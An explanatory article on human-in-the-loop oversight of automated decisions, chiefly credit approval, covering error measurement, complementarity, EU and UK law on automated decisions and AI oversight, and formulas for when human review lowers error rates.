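# Human-in-the-loop decision-making: when people catch AI errors, and when people and AI decide better together

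## What it means to keep a person in an automated decision

In human-in-the-loop decision-making, a person must act before the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes effect. The person may approve the output, correct it, or use it as advice in making their own decision. Organisations use this approach for credit approvals, medical diagnoses, recruitment and welfare claims, where a wrong answer can harm someone. They expect the person to catch the AI's errors, and often also to contribute something the AI lacks. Including a person does not guarantee either, and much depends on what exactly the person has to do.

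A bank reviewing a loan application might have a statistical model that estimates the applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and credit history. The bank can use that estimate in at least four ways.

The bank can let the model decide. If the estimate is below the bank's limit, the bank automatically releases the money. If it is above the limit, the bank sends a refusal letter without anyone opening the file in either case. This is automation, in which the AI's output takes effect with no person deciding the case. People chose the limit and the training data, but they did so before this applicant appeared.

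Alternatively, the model decides and a loan officer reviews the decision before the letter goes out. This puts a human in the loop because nothing happens until the officer acts. An officer who opens the file only after the applicant complains is checking a decision that has already taken effect. The Global Privacy Assembly is an international body of data protection authorities, and its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) reserves the term "human review" for this later stage, when the applicant can give their side. Below, "review" means the check before the letter goes out.

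Under a third design, AI advice, the model recommends and the officer makes the final choice. The officer sees a suggestion while the decision is still open, whereas a reviewer is given a finished decision. The Global Privacy Assembly divides the work more finely: a person may assess a decision the AI has made, may accept, reject or modify a recommendation, or may weigh the output as one input among many. It wants organisations to make clear to the person which role they have.

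In practice, a tool meant to advise can end up automating the decision. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Some scholars call this quasi-automation. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that the decisions were effectively automated, since officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. The test is whether officers would have noticed when it was wrong.

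Finally, the bank can let the model decide the clear cases and pass the rest to an officer, which is called deferral. The bank might approve automatically below a 5% estimated risk of default, refuse automatically above 40%, and send everything in between to an officer, so that only those applicants have a person in the loop. The bank needs to be able to trust the estimates, and it can if the model has good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The EDPS gives a welfare example: a system that checks benefit claims should alert a person, and if necessary hand over the case, when income records conflict with declared income. The EDPS also warns that systems do not hand over unusual cases unless someone has built in a way for them to do so.

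Some writers use "human in the loop" more broadly. *AI under supervision* (2024), from Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), includes both people who clean a system's training data and doctors who use AI for a first look at an X-ray. Data cleaning may prevent many errors, but it cannot stop an error the system has already made from affecting an applicant, so the narrower sense is more useful here.

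### What counts as an error

Counting errors requires a ground truth, the correct answer for each case. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) note in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that the decision-maker may not know it at the time, as long as someone can determine it later. For the loan, ground truth is whether the applicant would repay. If "positive" means a prediction of default, a false positive is an applicant the bank treats as likely to default who would have repaid. A false negative is an applicant the bank treats as safe who defaults. A false positive denies a creditworthy person the loan, while the bank bears the loss from a false negative, although defaulting also harms the borrower.

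The bank sees only some of these errors. It learns whether an applicant repays or defaults only if it makes the loan, and nobody finds out what the applicants it refused would have done. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as the problem of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the people the decision-maker accepted. Judges deciding on bail have the same problem, since they learn about reoffending only among the defendants they release.

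The gap can be very large. For the American lending platform LendingClub, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans issued in 2012, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications with no repayment outcome. LendingClub issued no loans for the 180,903 applications with credit scores below 660, so there are no outcomes to learn from in that group. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults, a rate of about 4%. That rate can't simply be applied to the rejected applicants, because the bank had turned away the people it thought most likely to default.

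So a lender can count its false negatives but has to estimate its false positives. This also limits what anyone can learn about a human reviewer. When an officer overturns a refusal, the bank can later check whether the borrower repaid, but it has no repayment record to check when an officer overturns an approval. Outcome feedback, which tells the decision-maker after each case what the right answer was, arrives late for approved loans and never for refused ones. A model's record on approved applicants also doesn't establish how good the model is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants alone systematically misstated both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for the full population of applicants.

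Even a recorded outcome may measure the wrong thing. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a lending scenario in which men face easier conditions than women, so repayment records overstate men's creditworthiness. A loan officer who adjusted for the difference could appear to be adding errors when judged against those records.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) contrasts reading a handwritten digit, which can reasonably be assumed to have one correct answer, with judging whether a comment is toxic, where people may disagree because they hold different and coherent views of what toxicity is. Making each rater pick a single answer hides these differences. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), which concerns language models used to grade text, proves that when a rating task is underspecified,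 forcing a single choice loses information even if no rater makes a mistake.

In neurological prognosis, experts may be asked what would have happened to a patient under another course of treatment, which nobody will ever observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats their answers as informative but not as ground truth, because disagreement among experts may reflect real uncertainty and not just careless rating.

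Loan decisions have some of this trouble too. HIIG asks whether a good credit decision is one that is good for the individual, the bank or society. The answers can differ. For example, a bank would record a loan as a success even if the borrower went without heating to repay it. Many experiments on people and AI avoid this difficulty by using tasks with a known answer, such as classifying images or estimating house prices. This makes error rates easy to compute, but leaves open how far the results apply to cases where people disagree about what counts as a good decision.

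### Two tests of success

When there is a ground truth, the success of a person and an AI working together can be judged by two standards. The easier one is that the pair does better than the person alone. The harder one, called complementarity, is that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

Hemmer and colleagues, who call it complementary team performance, write the condition in terms of loss, the average distance between a set of decisions and the ground truth:

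L(team) < min( L(person), L(AI) )

They illustrate it with an invented set of 25 cases in which the loss is the number of wrong answers. Alone, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15, but the two don't always fail on the same cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 2 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 5 |

The eight cases at the top right show unique human knowledge, which the person has and the AI lacks. If someone could always pick the better of the two answers, the only errors left would be the five cases that both get wrong.

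The team in the example ends with nine errors. It corrects six of the AI's 13 wrong answers, including three that neither the person nor the AI could have solved alone, and changes two of the AI's 12 correct answers to wrong ones. The correction rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the person corrects, here 6 out of 13, or 46%. The spoiling rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the person changes to wrong ones, here 2 out of 12, or 17%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the correction rate. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is the better guide, raises the spoiling rate.

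The team made nine errors, fewer than the person alone (15) or the AI alone (13), so it passes both tests. If it had made 14, it would still have done better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) make the same distinction in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review that pools 106 experiments, and call the harder result human–AI synergy. They also defend using the easier test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because a person will decide anyway and it is worth knowing whether the AI helps. An organisation that is free to automate needs the harder test, because otherwise it may be paying for a person who makes the results worse. The EDPS also warns against assuming that people and machines will naturally make up for each other's weaknesses, since a badly designed combination can pair human slowness and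 bias with a machine's inflexibility.

Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity between people and AI to differences in information and capability. In one of their experiments, people estimated house prices with help from a model that worked from tabular data, and the people could also see a photograph of the house. A loan officer who has met the applicant has a similar advantage. Even when the officer and the model have the same file, their capabilities differ, since a model can pick up small regularities across a huge number of past loans and a person can reason about an unusual one.

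*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) divides complementarity differently, by how it can be used. Between-task complementarity means that people and AI are good at different cases, so it helps to divide the cases between them. Within-task complementarity means that on a single case the person can tell good AI advice from bad and use it accordingly. In the paper's mathematical model, more between-task complementarity favours automating some cases, and more within-task complementarity favours having people and AI work on cases together. A bank whose officers are poor judges of AI advice might still gain from deferral.

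### Three meanings of "augmentation"

The usual word for people and AI working together is augmentation, and it causes trouble because researchers use it for three different things.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) use "augmentation" for a way of working in which people collaborate closely with machines to perform a task, unlike automation, where machines take the task over. Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for a result, in which the combination performs better than the person alone. Teodorescu, Morse, Awwad and Kane, whose 2021 typology concerns fairness, use the word for human oversight added to decisions that rely on machine learning, according to Boston College's *Machine learning systems need informed (i.e., human) oversight* (2021).

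The same arrangement can easily count as augmentation under one definition but not another. If loan officers work through each application with an AI adviser and make more errors than they did without it, Raisch and Krakowski would still call this augmentation, while Vaccaro and colleagues would call it a failure to augment. Teodorescu and colleagues would also apply the term to a compliance officer who examines an automated lending model's outcomes for signs of discrimination, even though the officer and the model never work on an application together.

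From here on, "augmentation" means that people and AI work together on the same task, whether or not the results are good. This is close to how Raisch and Krakowski use the term.

### How automation and augmentation lead to each other

Raisch and Krakowski were responding to three popular business books that advised managers to prefer augmentation to automation, two of which promised that this would improve company performance. They accept that an organisation has to choose one or the other for a given task at a given moment, but argue that the choice does not last.

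Raisch and Krakowski start with a task whose rules nobody can write down. The organisation cannot automate it yet, so experts work with a machine-learning system, supplying examples and rejecting the spurious patterns it finds. After enough rounds, the model may be robust enough to run without them. At JP Morgan Chase, experienced human resources managers spent a year with an AI system looking for reliable predictors of how job candidates would perform, removing those that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates. Raisch and Krakowski expect people to return to the task when conditions change. If bankers come to need data-science skills that played no part in the records of past employees, for example, the automated assessment will get worse and people will have to rework it.

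Automating one task also changes the tasks next to it. The fragrance company Symrise had its master perfumers work for two years with a system that drew on a database of 1.7 million fragrances, and then automated the generation of new formulas. The perfumers now work with the system before and after that step. They enter the customer's wishes and constraints, then choose one of the generated formulas and refine it, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

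Raisch and Krakowski argue that organisations run into problems when they commit to only automation or only augmentation. An organisation that automates everything it can loses the people who know how to change the process, or those people lose the skill. One that insists on augmentation takes on slow, expensive projects that often fail, and may then spend more to justify what it has already spent.

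In credit approval, neither automation nor human involvement guarantees fairness. Automation could remove a banker's prejudice about an applicant's ethnicity, gender or postcode, but it could also introduce new and more systematic discrimination from flawed data. People who test the model may catch that discrimination, but they may also pass their own biases on to it and then feel confirmed when its output matches their views.

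The company stories that illustrate this argument are second-hand. They show that augmentation can end in automation, but not how often it does or whether the decisions got better. Still, the mechanism is plausible for lending. A bank might begin with AI advice, automate the clear cases once it has a record of how loan officers and the model compare, and bring officers back when a recession makes the old repayment data a poor guide. The four ways of handling a loan would then be stages that one system passes through, and an error rate measured at one stage would be of little use for predicting the rate at the next.

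Raisch and Krakowski argued in the essay that complex managerial processes could not be fully automated in the foreseeable future, partly because a machine could do only the specific task it had been trained for. That reason is now outdated, because general-purpose language models don't have this limitation. They also argued that responsibility requires intentions, which they ascribed only to people, and that people can take responsibility only for a process over which they keep some control. This second reason does not depend on how capable the machine is.

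## Why sensitive decisions are said to need a person, and what the law requires

There are four common arguments for putting a person in the loop: only people can take responsibility, a person catches errors, a person knows things the model wasn't given, and an organisation owes a hearing and reasons to the people it makes decisions about. Policies often call all four "oversight". It helps to separate them because different evidence bears on each, and a design that satisfies one argument can still fail to satisfy another.

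### Four separate claims

The most familiar claim is that a person will catch the model's errors. For example, a loan officer may notice that the model wrongly refused a loan and correct the decision. Review lowers the error rate only if officers correct more errors than they introduce. A bank can test this by giving officers past cases with known outcomes and counting the errors before and after review. The argument doesn't depend on the reviewer being human. If a second model caught more errors than the officers, the same argument would be a reason to use that model instead.

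The claim that people know things the model doesn't is narrower. An officer may know that an applicant missed three payments because she was in hospital, or that the employer named in the file closed last week. This is unique human knowledge, and measuring the accuracy of decisions can also show whether it helps. The officer has this advantage only while the model lacks the information. The bank could ask applicants to explain missed payments and give their answers to a language model.

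People who defend hearings on principle think a lender owes an applicant one even if it doesn't change the decision. Suppose two lenders refuse exactly the same applicants and so have the same error rate. One tells each applicant why and lets them respond before the refusal becomes final, while the other sends a form letter. Many people would think the second lender had treated its applicants worse, but comparing error rates wouldn't reveal this difference. The relevant evidence is whether the applicant had a real chance to speak to someone with the power to change the decision, and whether the stated reasons were the ones that produced it. A hearing may also reduce errors by bringing out a fact that changes the decision.

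Accountability depends on who has to explain a decision, put it right and bear the consequences, not on how accurate the decision is. A bank can answer for a refusal that no officer looked at, because the bank is liable for its own decisions. An officer who signs 200 refusals a day may be formally accountable for them without really controlling any. The EDPS uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this situation, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

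Error rates do show how many more mistakes result from providing a hearing or an accountable signature. If officers' reviews add 40 wrong refusals a year, the bank should consider whether it could provide the reviews' other benefits in a way that doesn't wrongly refuse those 40 applicants.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

The main European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

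Organisations may take such decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented, according to *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. There must also be safeguards, including ways for the person to obtain human intervention, express their views and challenge the decision. These safeguards address the claim about hearings, and Article 22 sets no error rate. They also allow human review to happen only after the decision. For example, a bank that relies on consent can refuse an applicant automatically and have an officer look at the case only if the applicant objects, so there is no human in the loop in the sense used here.

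European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a decision still counts as "solely" automated unless a human reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by having an officer click "confirm" on every refusal. The guidelines didn't settle how the rule applies when one company produces a score and another company's employee acts on it.

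The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments and supplies it to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

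If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get an explanation of the score from either the lender or the agency. The lender could say that a person had made the decision, and it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency did know, but could say that it had decided nothing. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that this would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22" and leave a gap in legal protection. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. On the facts before the Court, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition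 in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has complained.

After SCHUFA, having an officer at the end of the process is no longer enough to show that a decision isn't automated. The ruling does not define how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly", but one obvious measure is how often the lender's decision follows the score. As with Durham's risk tool, though, frequent agreement may only mean that the score is good. Judging lenders by it could raise the error rate, because a bank could try to look independent by encouraging its officers to disagree more. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. An officer who overturns one in twenty of its decisions at random will, on average, correct 5 of the 100 errors and reverse 45 of the 900 correct decisions, leaving 140 errors instead of 100. Better evidence of independence would be a record of what the officer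 considered beyond the score, and of whether the decisions they overturned turned out to be wrong.

The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough.

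GDPR penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) attributes an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have taken it. This would make the contract exception much easier for a bank to use. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed on their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital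 Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the existing Article 22 remains law for now.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but it lets ministers specify by regulation what does and does not qualify.

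The Act also relaxes the prohibition. It still bans, with exceptions, solely automated significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, a British bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can automate a loan refusal as long as it tells the applicant about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

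The British and EU safeguards apply to solely automated decisions, so an applicant refused by a machine has a right to contest the refusal. Under these provisions, an applicant refused by an officer who has meaningfully considered the same score does not. The officer's involvement takes the place of that right, which is fair if the officer listens to the applicant, but an officer can be meaningfully involved without ever speaking to them. For consumer loans in the EU, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive narrows this gap by giving borrowers a right to an explanation and a review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing.

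### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

Article 22 concerns the individual decision, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates the system and its surroundings. The Act's strictest ordinary requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

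The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable them to remain aware of it, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. But a reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still accept a wrong recommendation, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must correct.

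Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each output. A bank that let its model decide loans might well comply if a trained employee watched the overall pattern of decisions and was ready to intervene, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each refusal.

The exception is remote biometric identification, for example when a system matches a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both. If the same misleading resemblance fools both of them, the figure stays close to 20%, which is why separate checks matter. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more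 true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of them, again independently, 19% are lost. That can be acceptable where a false match may lead to an arrest. However, EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate, and these are the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the wording of Article 14. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028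 to AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety rules. For those products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where the product rules give equivalent protection.

The high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change.

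Article 26 of the Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth complains in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. This goes too far on skills, but he has a point about attention and motivation. The omnibus also softened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI, but the text now on EUR-Lex expressly does not oblige them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

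### What would make oversight real

The EDPS oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. Its paper on human oversight has a stricter definition of "meaningful" than the British one, though it offers no legal interpretation. Under the EDPS definition, oversight is meaningful only if active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, so an officer who reads every file carefully but makes the decisions worse would not meet it.

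The EDPS takes four necessary conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and intentions that fit the role. The paper gives an example of failure for most of its points, and two of these examples show how an organisation can give an overseer the formal power to intervene and then take it away in practice.

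From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two did not match. The EDPS reports that staff formally responsible for validating the notices often processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume.

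Much of the paper's practical advice follows from cases like these. Organisations should give reviewers enough time, protect them from punishment for overriding the system, and show them examples of its failures during training. If time allows, reviewers can record their own answer before seeing the system's. To keep airport screeners attentive when real threats are rare, software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners immediately whether they spotted each one. A bank could similarly plant files with known errors among the ones its officers review. This would measure the correction rate directly, without waiting years for loans to default, although the planted errors would have to resemble the ones the model makes.

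The EDPS also recommends checking the work of human reviewers. A second person can review the first one's decision, or two people can decide without seeing each other's answers. Outside auditors can examine how heavily reviewers depend on the system. One audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The paper rightly treats this as a reason to look closer, not as proof that the police deferred to the tool.

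The EDPS draws on a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to "institutionalise distrust" by designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Laux would require organisations to justify a system in writing, rotate overseers, have several people share decisions, keep each overseer's mandate narrow, let affected people go to court, and test whether oversight works and publish the results. The last requirement matters most for the claim about errors, but the EDPS concludes that standard measures of oversight performance still need to be developed. Because its cases were picked to illustrate failure, they also cannot show how often its four conditions are enough when an organisation meets them.

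### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) doubts that better conditions would make human oversight effective. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, as Article 22 does. Some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Others call for "meaningful" human input, a phrase the UK's data protection regulator was already using in 2020 guidance. Green argues that all of these policies rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they cannot.

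The argument continues that, if oversight doesn't work, requiring it is harmful because it makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe enough to adopt. The requirement also shifts blame from the people who chose the algorithm to an official who was in no position to catch the error. The vendor can say that its product only advises, and the agency can say that the official made the decision.

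In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to disregard the scores, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. It did not have evidence that judges could tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones.

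Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This would shift the burden of proof from the algorithm's critics to the agency that wants to use it. For example, a child-protection agency that planned to rely on caseworkers to catch a risk tool's mistakes would have to test caseworkers with the tool before using it on families.

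The claim about errors seems right. An agency that defends a system by pointing to its reviewers should know how often they correct its errors and how often they spoil its correct decisions. The broader claim that people cannot do the job is harder to assess. Green's survey shows what the policies assume, but the evidence that people fail comes from separate studies of particular tasks and tools. Reviewers who fail at one task may manage another, and Poland's advisers failed partly because their managers would not let them succeed. Green and the EDPS agree on more than this suggests, since the EDPS cites Green's paper and also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. The second stage fits public agencies better than private firms, because a bank, for example, has no electorate and a regulator would have to stand in for the public.

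### Replies from agency, dignity and the right to contest

The legal scholar Jake Goldenfein shares much of this scepticism in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making). Goldenfein reads the empirical studies as consistently showing that oversight does not improve performance, and also doubts that it secures human agency or places responsibility fairly. But Goldenfein also criticises the research for drawing general conclusions from highly stylised experiments and for treating oversight as a single thing. The law may require a person as the final decision-maker, as the operator of a system, or as an input to a supply chain, and each arrangement divides control and liability differently. Article 22 seems closest to the first arrangement and Article 14 to the second. A finding that loan officers are poor at reviewing individual scores would then be weak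 evidence about whether a trained operator can notice that a system has started to go wrong and switch it off.

Other defences of oversight do not depend on performance. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns argues for what lawyers call individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits. A model's assessment of an applicant is based on what happened to other people with similar records. However accurate the model is on average, its assessment does not account for any way this applicant differs that the records leave out. On this view, a person who considers the case treats the applicant with a respect that a statistical generalisation cannot provide. Measuring accuracy can test the part of this argument that repeats the earlier claim about knowledge, but a better model would not resolve the concern about dignity.

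In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that people are better off with a human decision-maker. Human decisions can also be opaque, inconsistent and prejudiced, and Huq suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. An applicant may reasonably prefer an accurate machine to an inattentive officer. But Huq's alternative mainly protects the applicant's interest in a good answer, which is different from an interest in being heard.

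Many existing arrangements would also fail to meet the conditions set by the dignity argument. An officer who spends ten seconds confirming each refusal gives the applicant no individual consideration, so Green's complaint about empty oversight applies equally here. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), well before the current laws, Danielle Citron proposed that officials who hear appeals against automated decisions should learn about automation bias and explain in detail any reliance on the computer's answer. The explanation gives the affected person something specific to dispute.

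Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and get it changed, may not need a person in the loop. A bank could automate every decision and assign its experienced officers to appeals, where they would have the applicant's side of the story and more time per case. This would give applicants who appeal a better hearing than a hurried check of every file. Appeals would also give the bank some evidence about wrong refusals. But the original decision takes effect before the appeal, which is a serious drawback if the decision is to remove a child or stop a benefit. Appeals also help only people who know they can appeal and have the time and confidence to do it.

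## When human review lowers the error rate

Green wants agencies to show that their reviewers catch AI errors before the agencies rely on human review. Whether review lowers the error rate depends on how often reviewers correct the AI's wrong answers and how often they change its right answers to wrong ones. The more accurate the AI already is, the higher the first rate must be relative to the second.

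### How good a reviewer has to be

Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the correction rate and s the spoiling rate. After review, the correct decisions are the AI's right outputs that the reviewer left alone, plus its wrong outputs that the reviewer fixed:

final accuracy = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

Compared with the AI alone, review adds (1 − p)c correct decisions and removes ps. It lowers the error rate only if the first amount is larger, which rearranges to

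c / s > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right. A model with 95% accuracy has odds of 95 to 5, so a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a right one. At 99% accuracy, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. The last column below applies this to a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors.

| AI accuracy | c/s must exceed | Spoiling rate must stay below |
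|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

When a model is accurate, even a careful reviewer can add more errors than they remove, because most of the decisions they review are already correct. Suppose a model with 99% accuracy decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 10 wrong. If a loan officer corrects five of those errors but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions, the total rises to about 15 errors. An officer who overturns decisions at random is as likely to overturn a correct decision as a wrong one, and so reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

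The condition compares review with the AI alone, so a reviewer who fails it may still do better with the AI than without it.

It also treats all errors as equally bad. If they aren't, the bar moves in proportion to the costs:

c / s > p / (1 − p) × (cost of a spoiled decision ÷ cost of an uncorrected error)

If an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled decision, the required ratio at 95% accuracy falls from 19 to 1.9.

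In a yes-or-no decision, correcting a wrong answer removes one type of error and spoiling a right answer creates the other, so a bank should set separate thresholds for reviewing refusals and approvals. An officer who corrects a wrong refusal removes a false positive, and one who spoils a right refusal creates a false negative. Suppose that 90% of the model's refusals and 90% of its approvals are right, and that a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer. For review of refusals to reduce the bank's losses, the share of wrong refusals that officers correct must be more than 9 × 5 = 45 times the share of right refusals they spoil. For approvals, the ratio must exceed only 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8. A bank that considered only its own losses would therefore have officers check approvals, even though the case for giving applicants a hearing is about refusals. An applicant would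 also consider a wrong refusal much worse than the bank does.

Reviewers' time also costs money. If checking a file costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, review has to remove at least two more errors than it adds per 100 files to pay for itself. If the model makes only one error per 100 files, even a perfect reviewer would cost more than they save.

### The same test for AI advice

With AI advice, the person might have reached the right answer unaided, so the calculation also needs the person's own accuracy, h. Let f be the share of the person's errors that correct advice fixes, and m the share of the person's right answers that wrong advice loses. The pair's accuracy is then

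p[h + f(1 − h)] + (1 − p)h(1 − m)

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, derive two conditions from this formula using R, the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's odds. The person does better with advice than alone if R > m/f. The AI alone does better than the pair if R > (1 − m)/(1 − f). The pair therefore does better than both the person alone and the AI alone only if R lies between those two values.

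Suppose the person is right 72% of the time and the AI 77%. Correct advice fixes 60% of the person's errors, and wrong advice loses 30% of the person's right answers. When the advice is correct, the person ends up right in 88.8% of cases: the original 72%, plus 60% of the remaining 28%. When it is wrong, only 70% of the 72% survive, or 50.4%. Weighting these by how often the AI is right gives

0.77 × 0.888 + 0.23 × 0.504 = 0.80

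The pair reaches about 80%, better than either alone. R is 1.30, between the limits of 0.5 and 1.75.

If the same person works with an AI that is 95% accurate, the pair's accuracy rises to about 87%. This is a large improvement for the person, but the pair makes more than twice as many errors as the AI would alone. With these habits, the pair is more accurate than either alone only when the AI's accuracy is between about 56% and 82%. Even with a perfect AI, the pair would reach only 88.8%, because the person would still ignore some of the correct advice.

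Human review lowers the error rate when the correction rate divided by the spoiling rate is greater than the AI's odds of being right. In the example, the person and the AI together end up right on 50.4% of the AI's wrong outputs (the correction rate) and wrong on 11.2% of its right ones (the spoiling rate), a ratio of 4.5. Odds of 4.5 to 1 correspond to an accuracy of about 82%, so at these rates review lowers the error rate only if the AI is less accurate than that.

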